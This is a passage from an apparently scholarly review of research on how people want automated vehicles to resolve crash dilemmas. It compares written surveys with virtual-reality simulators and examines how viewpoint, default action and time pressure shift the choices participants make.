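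Paulo and colleagues call inaction the most attractive rule, perhaps because it involves no deliberate decision to kill. But participants never chose directly between the three rules. The ranking comes from how often participants preferred each rule to picking a victim, and a majority of answers favored the rule in all three cases. Omission bias, which also appears in other tasks, may have raised the figure for inaction independently of any concern for impartiality.

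The figure for alternation has a different problem, because the option offered still depended on personal characteristics. In the status dilemma, it meant alternating between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person. A car would have to identify who is a doctor, have a record of whom it or another car had killed last time, and use the difference in status to select the next victim. Alternating between staying on course and swerving would ignore personal characteristics, and participants might have liked it better.

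Inaction is much simpler to carry out because, as *To crash or swerve?* points out, a car that stays in its lane by default needs no information about the alternatives or their probabilities. But a rule that ignores who people are can still harm some groups more than others. If children run into the road more often than adults do, a car that always stays on course will kill more children than one that chooses at random whether to swerve, even though its software never estimates anyone's age.

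### A mother and her child

All the dilemmas in that survey had one potential victim on each side, so every rule led to exactly one death. Paulo and colleagues describe a case in which the rules differ more sharply. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it swerves left, it kills only the child. If it swerves right, it kills only the mother. If it stays on course, it kills them both.

| Rule | Result | Average deaths |
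|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Both die | 2 |
| Random choice among all three options | The child, the mother or both die, with equal probability | 1.33 |
| Save as many lives as possible | The car swerves, but the rule gives no direction | 1 |
| Save as many lives as possible, then choose at random | Either the child or the mother dies, with equal probability | 1 |

Inaction, the most popular rule in the survey, gives the worst result here. It treats the mother and the child impartially, but it kills both when one could have been saved. A random choice among all three options would also kill both a third of the time. It is hard to believe that many of the participants who chose inaction would want it in this case. The 76% figure is no evidence that they would, because they were never asked about a case in which inaction would kill an extra person.

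Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, for example by first excluding any option that kills more people than necessary and then choosing at random among the rest. This fits Bigman and Gray's finding that most people want cars to save the larger number but to ignore personal features. It would still give the mother and the child equal chances, although many mothers would want the car to save the child. A rule of staying on course could not replace the random choice here, because staying on course would kill both. The car has to swerve, and that rule gives no basis for choosing a direction.

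## What virtual reality adds to a written question

Most of the answers described so far came from people who read a scenario or looked at a drawing of one. Immersive elicitation records the choices people make inside a simulated scene, usually shown in a virtual-reality headset. Researchers who use it suspect that people who see a child in the road and have to steer may not do what they would choose on a form.

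*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, uses definitions from earlier work for two terms that recur in this research, immersion and presence. Immersion is a participant's psychological reaction of being enveloped by the virtual environment and interacting with it. Presence is the sense of physically being in a given place, and more immersion should produce a stronger sense of presence.

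### One trial from the driver's seat

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, describe a typical set-up. The participant wears a headset and noise-cancelling headphones and is alone in a virtual car moving at a constant 36 km/h. He can't brake, and can only switch between two lanes. Fog hides everything more than 55 metres ahead. Eventually two figures emerge from it, one in each lane, perhaps a child and an elderly man. He loses control of the car 15 metres before the collision, so that he can't try to slip between the lanes. This gives him four seconds to choose, and a rising tone warns him when he is about to lose control. Five metres before the collision the screen goes black for two seconds, and then the next trial begins.

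Participants first practise by dodging traffic pylons and look at each type of figure they will meet. The experimenters also tell them, truthfully, that nobody can see what they choose. Ethics guidelines ruled out showing the impact, so the screen goes black and participants never learn whether the person they hit was killed or only injured.

### Does a key press count as behaviour?

Kallioinen and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, divide research on moral dilemmas into studies of judgments (what people claim is right) and studies of actions (what people do). The main claim for virtual reality is that it captures action as well as judgment, though researchers who use it put this fairly modestly. Navarrete and colleagues, who built an early virtual trolley dilemma in 2012, accepted that real actions have legal, reputational and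 long-term emotional consequences that virtual ones lack.

Pressing a key in virtual reality is an action, but the participant knows that nobody will die. Researchers can't directly test whether the key press predicts real driving better than a written answer would, because they would have to stage fatal crashes. They can only compare the two formats. If the answers differ, the format matters, but the difference alone does not show which answer is closer to what the person would do on a real road.

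### Pushing the man off the bridge

The largest differences between virtual and written responses come from the footbridge case, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five people. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 psychology students to a virtual or written version. In the virtual version, students stood on the bridge behind a large person. After 30 seconds, a voice told them that a train was coming. Twenty-five seconds later, it said they could save the people on the track by pushing the large person, but that the choice was theirs. They then had ten seconds to push with a joystick or do nothing.

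Of the 20 students who wore the headset, 14 (70%) pushed. Of the 20 who read the case, four (20%) said that pushing was morally acceptable and two said that they would do it. In a second study with 60 members of the public, 19 of the 30 who wore the headset (63%) pushed, while three of the 30 readers (10%) found pushing acceptable and three said they would do it. Because the groups in the first study were small, its 50-point gap between pushing and finding it acceptable has a margin of error of about 27 points, but the second study showed a similar gap of 53 points.

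When asked "Would you do it?", only 10% of readers in each study predicted that they would push. This is surprising because one might expect people's predictions about an act to match their behavior much more closely than their judgments of whether the act is right do.

Francis and colleagues checked several mundane explanations. Another 40 students answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. Experience with video games did not predict who pushed. The victims' cries for help cannot explain much either, because in both studies most of those who pushed did so before the cries began. Participants' heart rates rose by about five beats per minute in the virtual dilemma, which suggests that they did not treat it as a neutral exercise, but the size of the rise did not predict their choice.

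The voice is harder to dismiss. The written version stated that the stranger would die and the five workmen would live, whereas the voice mentioned only saving people. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, the philosopher Erick Ramirez objects that the voice also suggested pushing, so the idea did not come from the participants' own moral reasoning. Participants had also just completed a practice task in which they pushed a virtual object when they heard a tone. Some may have pushed the man because they thought they were supposed to. The joystick test could not rule this out because it included neither the voice nor the practice task.

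Later studies narrow down the possible causes of the gap. Francis, Gummerum and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, reused the virtual footbridge but had every participant do both the virtual and the written task. The gap remained, so it can't be due to differences between the people in two separate groups. Other teams varied the scene. The table gives the comparisons for which Pucci and Gagliardi report separate figures, including two for the case in which a lever diverts the trolley. The percentages are the shares of people, or of answers, that favoured sacrificing one person to save more.

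| Study | Case | Written version | Virtual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, general public | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| Francis and colleagues (2017), with a robotic arm | Footbridge | 41% | 54% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo group | Footbridge | 25% | 75% |
| Terbeck and colleagues (2021) | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |
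| Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023), pushing | Footbridge | 18% | 53% |
| Patil and colleagues (2014) | Lever | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues (2020) | Lever | 77% | 82% |

The virtual version produced more utilitarian choices than the written one every time, although the gap in the footbridge dilemma ranged from 12 to 53 points. Maćkiewicz and colleagues revised both the scene and the written text and still found a gap of 34 points, so a single detail of the original scene is unlikely to explain the difference.

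It is much less clear why the gap exists. Francis and colleagues favour Fiery Cushman's theory, on which seeing five people on the track gives the outcome more weight against the learned aversion to pushing. Terbeck and colleagues found some support for this in the reasons participants gave. Participants who wore the headset talked more about the people involved, and those who read the case talked more about the consequences for themselves. But when Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the deaths of the five more conspicuous, participants did not push more often. Replacing the push with a gesture, which should have weakened the aversion to the act, made no difference either. Cushman's theory, the leading explanation, has therefore failed two direct tests, though the effect itself looks fairly robust.

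### The same comparison on the road

Sütfeld and colleagues made the corresponding comparison for traffic in a 2019 study in which people chose which of two victims to spare. In the first experiment, 43 people wore a headset and 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone made 20 choices in a rendered street, seen from the driver's seat, and 20 in a version that replaced the street with words and simple symbols on a grey background. The second experiment, with 93 people, presented both versions in the headset and varied the time allowed for each choice.

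The format made little difference to whom people spared, and participants strongly favoured the young whether they saw figures or read words. The clearest difference was that participants valued the elderly more when they saw them in a rendered street than when they read about them. The evidence for this is strong in the second experiment but only suggestive in the first. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" on its own conveys nothing about a person except age. But some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults in the rendered street, so they may simply have mistaken some elderly figures for younger people.

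The researchers conclude that the formats measure very similar things. This is a reasonable conclusion from the comparison between words and pictures, but the evidence on the headset is weaker. Only the first experiment compared a headset with a screen, and its results were mostly inconclusive. For instance, the estimated effect of the headset on the value of an elderly person had a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.0 in log-odds, which includes both no effect and a large one. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

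The rendered street may also have added less sense of presence than one would expect. In the second experiment, participants rated how easily they could put themselves in the situation at 5.1 out of 7 for the rendered street and 4.2 for the written version. Readers could evidently imagine the scene quite well from the text alone.

### Why the gap is larger on the footbridge

Sütfeld and colleagues point out that philosophers designed the classic dilemmas to make moral principles collide. In the footbridge dilemma, a rule against killing conflicts with the aim of saving more people, so anything that shifts attention from one to the other can change the answer. When a driver must hit either a child or a pensioner, someone is hurt either way, so the answer depends mostly on how the driver values the two. Virtual reality gives people no obvious reason to change those values. People are also familiar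 with traffic, so they may have settled reactions to it that they can use in any format.

If this explanation is right, the lever case should show a smaller gap than the footbridge, because people feel little aversion to pulling a lever. The lever gaps in the table, 5 and 19 points, broadly support this. Part of the contrast is arithmetical, because when 76% of written answers are already utilitarian, the figure can't rise by 50 points. In terms of odds, the increase from 76% to 95% in the study by Patil and colleagues is about sixfold, not far from the ninefold increase among the students in the footbridge case. Choices between a child and an adult on the road are similarly one-sided in every format, so a headset can't make them much more one-sided.

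The two kinds of study also differ in design. Sütfeld and colleagues gave each participant both words and pictures, so someone who had spared the child in one format may have wanted to be consistent in the other. Patil and colleagues saw signs of this with the lever. People who saw the virtual version first tended to keep their choices in the written one, while those who read the dilemmas first changed their answers more often. But participants in the alcohol study also answered both versions of the footbridge dilemma, and the gap was still large, so a wish for consistency does not always hide a difference.

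A more serious limitation is that the traffic comparison always set one potential victim against another, so it can't show whether a headset makes drivers more willing to hit one person to save several, which is the closest traffic equivalent of what changed on the footbridge. Pucci and Gagliardi report that Zhou and Zhu (2023) included groups in a driving study and concluded that immersion encourages utilitarian decisions, but different people took part in the written and virtual experiments. So far, there is good evidence that headsets and questionnaires agree on preferences about age and gender, but whether they agree on preferences about the number of victims is largely untested.

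### Saving others by driving into a chasm

The largest driving experiment of this kind did test how the number of people at risk affected choices, but it had no written version for comparison. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, and Bergmann and colleagues both report on it. The experiment had 216 participants, and the analysis covered 189 of them, two-thirds of them men, with an average age of 24. All the human figures were male so that their gender could not affect the choices.

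When choosing between one adult and a group of two, four or six, drivers hit the single adult in 95.4% of trials. About 90% spared a child rather than a standing adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared an adult rather than an elderly man. To save two adults, 85% drove onto the pavement and hit one adult there, and about 92% did so to save three or more.

A lane change can be hard to interpret. For example, the researchers included a kneeling adult who was as tall as the child. When the choice was between the child and a standing adult, 90% of drivers spared the child. That share fell to 79% when the adult was kneeling, and 62% spared the kneeling adult over a standing one. Faulhaber and colleagues treat the kneeling man as a control for height and conclude that drivers were responding to age rather than height. Bergmann and colleagues treat him as more likely to suffer a serious injury, because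 his head is lower, and conclude that drivers were protecting the vulnerable. Both interpretations fit the choices. With a questionnaire, researchers could have specified whether the kneeling was meant to control for height or to indicate vulnerability, or asked people for their reasons.

In another set of trials, the car was on a mountain road with two to seven adults in one lane and a chasm in the other. Drivers could save the group only by going over the edge.

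| Adults in the other lane | Drivers who chose the chasm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | about 70% |

Faulhaber and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures and found that a threshold between four and five people fit best. They conclude that people are consistently willing to sacrifice themselves to save five or more. But that threshold describes the average across drivers, and when Bergmann and colleagues sorted the same drivers individually, few matched it. 39% chose the chasm every time and 20% never did, so most made the same choice whatever the size of the group. Only 17% switched to self-sacrifice at some number and then stuck with it, and fewer than 4% of all drivers switched between four and five. The other 24% followed no consistent pattern.

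The experiment does not establish that half of all drivers would die for two strangers. As Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation may not trigger a person's survival responses, and going over a virtual cliff does not harm the driver. The scene may also have made some participants less willing to sacrifice themselves, since some said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. A driver who thought that the group would survive the impact, but that he would not survive the fall, could hit the group to minimise harm rather than to put himself first.

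Participants' willingness to sacrifice themselves varies widely across other simulator studies, which suggests that simulators do not measure it reliably. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment by Benvegnù and colleagues (2021) in which none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves, and another by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which the 60 participants mostly did, especially for children and women. Frison and colleagues (2016) told drivers their chance of survival, and drivers who were certain to die still refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios.

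### The price of realism

Virtual reality is expensive, which limits both the number of participants and the number of choices each can make. Sütfeld and colleagues mention the specialised hardware and long development time, and recommend simple online presentations where cost matters. They consider headsets useful for complex, moving traffic situations that are difficult to explain in words or still pictures. Long sessions can also make people nauseous, so Sütfeld and colleagues kept each block of trials short in their 2017 study. Headsets that people own at home might make larger samples possible. Kissel and colleagues (2023) ran a study this way with 33 people. Everyone given the trolley case pulled the lever, and 60% of those given the footbridge case pushed the man. These results were similar to those from the laboratory.

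Spending more on virtual reality would not give participants' choices real consequences. In both the traffic comparison by Sütfeld and colleagues and the footbridge study, frequent video game players chose much like other participants, and researchers cite this as evidence that participants do not treat the task as a game. This evidence is rather weak, because people who never play games also know that the figures aren't real.

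Making the scene more convincing also raises an ethical problem. Ramirez and his colleague Scott LaBarge argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is wrong to do so in a simulation that the person experiences as real. Pucci and Gagliardi write that a footbridge scene that felt fully real would be the best test of behaviour but would risk traumatising the people who pushed. Researchers therefore black out collisions and turn away people who have been through a traumatic car accident, although their views on crashes might be worth hearing. In the experiment with 189 drivers, another 15 people left before the end because they felt sick or disagreed with the task. They made up only 7% of those tested, too few to overturn a result of 90%, but the data exclude anyone who quits rather than run over a figure of a child.

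The driver's seat may also not be the right place to put participants. Sütfeld and colleagues put them there so that vehicles could follow human decisions, but nobody steers an automated vehicle, and steering seems to change the experience. In the study by Benvegnù and colleagues, participants felt more responsible and more agitated when they drove into a dilemma themselves than when a self-driving car did. De Melo and colleagues avoided this by asking people to program their vehicle in advance, which is closer to what a manufacturer does, although they still asked about the participant's own car. A rule for a whole fleet also affects pedestrians, and *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) reports that perspective strongly determines which action people prefer. Virtual reality could just as easily give participants the pedestrian's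 view.

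## How viewpoint, default action and time pressure change the answers

Researchers can use a headset to show participants the crash from the pavement as easily as from the driver's seat. In a questionnaire, they can ask participants to imagine either viewpoint with one line of instruction. They have also changed whom the car will hit if it does nothing, and cut the time for answering from several minutes to one second.

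Changes like these can alter which option some people favour, or they can make choices noisier without altering anyone's preference. Suppose 80% of people spare a child rather than an adult when they have plenty of time, but only 65% do so in a hurry. Time pressure may have changed some people's preferences, but the result would also be 65% if half the respondents pressed a key at random and the rest answered as before.

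Random presses pull a result towards 50%. A fall from 80% to 65% could come from random presses or from a real change in preferences, but a rise to 90% or a fall to 35% can't come from random presses alone. Researchers can also measure random pressing directly by including choices with an obvious answer, such as whether the car should hit a pedestrian or steer into an empty lane.

### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

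People may approve of a rule in general and dislike it once they imagine themselves in the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and the share rose with the number of lives that would be saved.

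In the third survey, participants imagined themselves in the car, either alone or with someone else. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a relative was with them than when they were alone, but the average was still above the midpoint of the scale (a 95% interval of 54 to 66 out of 100). When they rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the one that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

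Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects its passengers. The third survey suggests that viewpoint explains the smaller part of this result. Participants who imagined a relative beside them still mostly approved of the sacrifice, and their answers changed much more when the question was about buying.

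A government could try to solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Average support for the regulation was below the midpoint even when participants imagined only themselves at risk, with ten pedestrians to save. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

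The arithmetic behind this warning is sound. Suppose that ordinary traffic kills 1,000 people a year in a region, that automated vehicles would prevent 900 of those deaths, and that the regulation would prevent one more. Delaying the vehicles by a single day would lead to about 2.5 more deaths, and the regulation would take about two and a half years to prevent as many.

It is much less certain that the regulation would cause a delay. The surveys described the passenger's death and then asked about buying, which may have given the crash rule more weight than it would have when people actually buy a car. Kim and colleagues had Korean respondents compare whole vehicles, with the price, accident risk and liability also listed, and found that whom the vehicle protected had no significant effect on its appeal. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves caution that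 the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and might not last.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Researchers can isolate the effect of viewpoint only if they keep the question the same, as Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) did in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. The paper reports seven studies with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, a car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian, and participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. They chose to kill the pedestrian in 32.4% of choices made as passengers, 30.7% made as observers and 22.8% made as pedestrians. Viewpoint made a difference of about ten percentage points, but most people who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice themselves.

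In the last study, 128 people came to a laboratory in Denmark and judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three viewpoints, with one, two or four people on each side. When they had up to a minute for each choice, they sacrificed the pedestrians 57.9% of the time as passengers, 49.6% as observers and 43.1% as pedestrians. Random presses could not have caused the majority to change sides with the viewpoint. The laboratory result may overstate the effect, because people who answer the same dilemmas in three roles can guess what the researchers are looking for. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 2.9 times as high for passengers as for pedestrians in the laboratory, but only 1.6 times as high in the first study, where each person had one role.

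Kallioinen and colleagues, in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found that viewpoint mattered in fewer situations. In their virtual-reality study, 184 people watched a car head for each of two groups in turn and said which action was more acceptable. Viewpoint had no significant effect on their choices between children and twice as many adults, or between people on the pavement and twice as many in the road. When the car could spare two pedestrians by hitting a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van. Passengers clearly differed from pedestrians and observers only when the alternative was a cliff, which they were less willing to go over. This makes sense if participants thought they would probably survive hitting a van but not falling off a cliff.

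Participants who imagined themselves as pedestrians showed no sign of wanting to be saved at another pedestrian's expense. In the second study, an online study of 368 people, participants judged whether a car should stay on course or swerve into a single pedestrian. Most groups became much more willing to accept the swerve once it would save two people. But among participants who imagined standing in the path of a human driver, acceptance rose significantly only when the swerve would save three, even though they would be among those saved.

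Later research found stronger effects. In the four experiments on viewpoint in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, though less so as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no evidence that a wish to give socially approved answers had distorted the results. There is good evidence that viewpoint changes answers when the choice is between passengers and pedestrians, but estimates of how much differ widely.

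Results for observers vary between studies, so their answers can't be assumed to be neutral. In the six online studies by Frank and colleagues, observers hardly differed from passengers, perhaps because most participants used cars often. In the Danish laboratory, observers' answers fell between those of passengers and pedestrians, and in the cliff scenario they sided with the pedestrians. Observers can also be less sure of their answers. When choosing between children and adults, observers who preferred to endanger the adults rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, compared with 56 to 59 for pedestrians who made the same choice.

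Frank and colleagues recommend balancing the viewpoints of everyone the vehicle's decision affects. This is better than letting participants imagine whichever role they like, but giving each viewpoint equal weight is also a choice. One could argue for giving the pedestrian's viewpoint more weight in a city where far more people walk past automated vehicles than ride in them.

### Human drivers and automated ones

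People mostly want the same decisions from a machine as from a person. In the fifth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants gave self-sacrifice a median moral rating of 70, whether a human driver or an algorithm performed it. They were more willing for the law to require it of algorithms than of human drivers, although average support was below the midpoint of the scale in both cases. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* also cites several studies in which people wanted humans and machines to make similar choices.

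Kallioinen and colleagues found some differences between judgements of human drivers and self-driving cars, mainly that people more strongly preferred self-driving cars to minimise harm. Answers also varied more by viewpoint when the driver was human. When a self-driving car could save pedestrians by endangering its occupant, people in all three roles (occupant, pedestrian and observer) accepted this significantly more when there were two pedestrians instead of one. With a human driver, the increase became significant at three pedestrians for people in the occupant's role and at four for observers, while those in the pedestrian's role already tended to favour swerving to save one person. These thresholds mark where a difference became statistically detectable, which isn't necessarily where people changed their minds, and the evidence that the pattern differs between human-driven and self-driving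 cars is fairly weak.

People may also act differently when programming a car than when driving one, even if they judge both roles by the same standard. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which participants who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than participants who drove a simulator.

### When staying on course is itself a choice

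In a 2017 driving experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues found an omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over equal harm from action. This bias led drivers to stay in their lane about 61.5% of the time when the two obstacles had equal value. Players of the Moral Machine chose to stay on course only 53% of the time.

Part of the difference may come from how people give their answers. A driver in the simulator stays in lane by doing nothing, whereas a Moral Machine player has to click on a picture of one outcome or the other, so staying on course takes as much action as swerving. Frank and colleagues also used pairs of pictures, and in their second study they reversed the default, so that the car would hit a barrier and kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian. This barely changed the answers: the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 0.87 times what they were with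 the original default, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.16.

An omission bias as strong as the one in the driving experiment would have multiplied these odds by about 0.39, which is well outside the interval. A bias as weak as the Moral Machine's would have multiplied them by about 0.79, so the second study can't rule it out. In the Danish laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.18, which makes even a bias that weak unlikely.

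An experiment by Navarrete and colleagues (2012), which Pucci and Gagliardi review, made the same comparison with a virtual trolley. Some participants had to pull a lever to save five people, and others could save them by leaving the lever alone. Participants who had to act were more physiologically aroused, but they saved the five in 90.5% of cases, compared with 88.5% when no action was needed. Skulmowski and colleagues removed the default by blocking the middle of three tracks, so drivers had to turn one way or the other. In that experiment, 96% of choices saved the larger group.

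Despite these results, the default may still decide cases in which nothing else does. In the online study by Kallioinen and colleagues, almost nobody wanted the car to swerve when one pedestrian stood ahead and another stood to the side. When four stood ahead instead of one, nearly everyone did. Both figures are a model's predictions for a typical participant. Such predictions tend to be more extreme than the raw percentages, but that can't explain so large a change. The default had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, which is compatible with this because the two groups there were seldom alike.

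The online study can't show that people were simply reluctant to act, because they may have wanted to protect someone who was not in the car's way. Participants found it more acceptable for the car to swerve onto another road (a predicted 88%) than onto a pavement (76%).

Drivers may not see staying in lane as inaction. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) point out that someone already steering the car may feel responsible for harm in either lane. They estimated the omission bias at 1.4 in log-odds (95% interval 0.4 to 2.6) in their first experiment and 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) in their second. The preference for sparing female victims was two to four times as large, and the preference for sparing the young was larger still.

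### One second to decide

The drivers in the 2017 experiment also completed a block of nine trials in which they had one second to choose instead of four. Their choices became much less consistent:

- In trials with an empty lane, they hit the only obstacle 12.0% of the time, up from 2.8%.
- The range of the fitted values, from the least to the most valued obstacle, fell by half.
- The accuracy of the value-of-life scale fell from 91.6% to 80.75%.
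- The bias towards staying in lane disappeared.

Drivers changed lanes more often, 1.04 times per trial on average compared with 0.82, which suggests they had not simply run out of time to press a key. If they had, more of them would have stayed in their starting lane and the bias would have grown.

There are two simple ways in which noise could have produced these results. One is that drivers distinguished less sharply between the obstacles, so that every gap between values shrank by half. The boy's lead of 0.64 over the man would become 0.32, and the predicted share of drivers who spare him would fall from 65.5% to

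$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.32}} = 57.9\%.$$

The other is that drivers kept the same preferences but sometimes pressed a key at random. A random press hits the only obstacle half the time, so an error rate of 12% implies that 24% of presses were random. If 95% of drivers wanted to spare one of two victims, the observed share would be

$$0.76 \times 95\% + 0.24 \times 50\% = 84.2\%.$$

The table applies both kinds of noise to preferences of different strengths.

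| Share who would spare the favoured victim without the added noise | If all gaps halve | If 24% of presses are random |
|---|---|---|
| 65.5% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 87.9% |

Neither kind of noise changes which victim most people spare. The two kinds have similar effects on ordinary preferences, and it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. They differ most when people are almost unanimous, because random presses keep every result at or below 88%.

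Some signs suggest that random presses were the main cause. Sütfeld and colleagues report that the most extreme items on the scale, the empty lane and the groups, were no longer well separated from the neighbouring categories. A ceiling of 88% would have this effect because it makes an overwhelming preference look much like a strong one. The size of the fall in accuracy also roughly fits this explanation. An error rate of 2.8% implies that 5.6% of presses were random even with four seconds. If that share rose to 24% and nothing else changed, accuracy should have fallen from 91.6% to about 83.5%, a drop three-quarters as large as the actual one.

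The error rate is uncertain, however, because only about 100 trials in each condition had an empty lane. The true rate under the one-second limit could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. Sütfeld and colleagues say they can't tell whether the preferences had become less clear-cut or the errors explain the whole difference.

The disappearance of the omission bias is harder to interpret. Halving a bias of 0.47 would still leave drivers in their lane about 56% of the time, and random presses would do so about 59% of the time. Knowing the starting lane improved the model's fit by about 15 points under the four-second limit but only about 1 point under the one-second limit, as we would expect if the starting lane were irrelevant. The shift may therefore be real. If staying in lane counts as the deontological choice, the shift is the opposite of what Greene's and Cushman's theories predict, which is more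 deontological answers under time pressure. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that one second may be too short for either theory to apply.

The second experiment in their 2019 study tested very short limits again. Participants had 1.2 seconds when they saw a rendered street and 1.6 seconds when they read words, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 seconds in the slow condition. The hurried participants favoured the young less strongly and were less inclined to sacrifice the elderly. Their preference for female victims may also have weakened, but the evidence was inconclusive. Noisier answers would weaken all three preferences. There was no sign that time pressure changed the omission bias, which conflicts with the 2017 result. But this experiment found no clear omission bias to begin with, so there was little bias for time pressure to reduce.

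A driving simulator study by Samuel and colleagues (2020), described by Pucci and Gagliardi, shows how easily researchers can mistake a failure to steer in time for a moral preference. With two seconds to act and poor visibility, only 43% of drivers steered away from five pedestrians and towards one, compared with roughly 90% in the virtual trolley experiment. But only 62.5% avoided the five even when the other lane was empty. Nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting nobody, so more than a third of these drivers must have failed to carry out the choice they wanted. If 62.5% were able to steer away in time and 90% of those wanted to, about 56% would have saved the five. With only 32 drivers split between the two scenes, the study can't distinguish 56% from 43%, so it can't show that pressure made drivers less utilitarian.

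### Deadlines of five seconds or more

With five or eight seconds to answer, people can usually press the key they mean to press, and the results look different. In an experiment by Suter and Hertwig (2011), summarised by Sütfeld and colleagues, some participants had to answer within eight seconds and others had to deliberate for three minutes first. The hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers in high-conflict cases such as the footbridge. In a second experiment with no deadline, participants were told either to answer intuitively or to deliberate, and the intuitive group again gave fewer utilitarian answers. Usually only a minority would push the stranger off the footbridge, so random answers should have made pushing more common. The decrease therefore looks like a genuine shift.

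Distracting people seems to have a similar effect. Pucci and Gagliardi report that Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants trolley and footbridge dilemmas while varying their mental load. The share of utilitarian answers fell from 33% under a low load to 20% under a high one, again moving away from 50%.

Frank and colleagues tested how time pressure affects choices in dilemmas involving cars. In their first study, with one passenger against one pedestrian, participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time with a five-second limit and 36.5% with a thirty-second limit. Hurried participants agreed more on sparing the pedestrian, which random answering can't explain because it would have brought the split closer to even.

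However, the survey software could not enforce the deadlines, so the researchers removed people in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds and people in the thirty-second group who took less, about a quarter of the participants in total. In two later studies without deadlines, people who took longer were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian. Removing slow people from one group and fast people from the other could therefore have created a difference even if the deadline had no effect.

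The Danish laboratory study avoided this problem by enforcing the deadlines and keeping every participant in the analysis. Observers sacrificed the pedestrians in 38.8% of choices with a five-second limit and 49.6% with a sixty-second limit. The gap was about as large for people in the pedestrian's role, but only three percentage points for those in the passenger's role. This study is better evidence than the online studies that time pressure shifts preferences, and it suggests a smaller effect.

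Frank and colleagues describe hurried answers as deontological and slower ones as more utilitarian. Their third study, with two passengers and one pedestrian, fits that description. Participants in the pedestrian's role sacrificed the pedestrian 4.3% of the time when hurried and 60% when not, although each group had only about 50 people. But hurried participants might have wanted to protect the pedestrian however many people were on each side. If so, they should make more utilitarian choices than unhurried ones when there are four pedestrians and one passenger, because protecting the pedestrians is then also the utilitarian choice. The Danish study included such cases, but Frank and colleagues estimated one overall effect of time pressure, which can't show whether hurried people paid less attention to numbers.

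A preference for protecting the person outside the car would also explain a result that Pucci and Gagliardi report from Wang and colleagues (2023). Their 60 participants had to choose between sacrificing themselves and killing a pedestrian on a mountain road. Most chose to sacrifice themselves, and they did so more often with five seconds to decide than with thirty. Time pressure therefore made self-preservation less common, at least in a simulation where nobody could be hurt.

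Hurried people were less willing to push a stranger off a bridge or run over a pedestrian. Cushman's theory could explain both findings, because we have learned from experience that doing either is wrong. This is not settled, though, as Sütfeld and colleagues cite two papers, by Tinghög and colleagues (2016) and Bago and De Neys (2018), that found no influence of time constraints on moral judgment.

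Hurried answers may also depend more on what is already on people's minds. Before a driving task, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in another experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, prompted some participants to feel protective, as parents do. Those participants hit the child less often than others did when they had to decide quickly, but not when they had more time. A researcher who collects quick answers may therefore be measuring the effect of an earlier question or a recent news story.

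### Does haste matter if the rule is written at leisure?

One could object that these results about deadlines are irrelevant because the people who write the vehicle's rules have months or years to decide, even though the vehicle itself may have only milliseconds to act. On this view, to learn what the public would choose in the rule-writer's position, we should ask people who have had time to think and ignore answers given under a one-second deadline.

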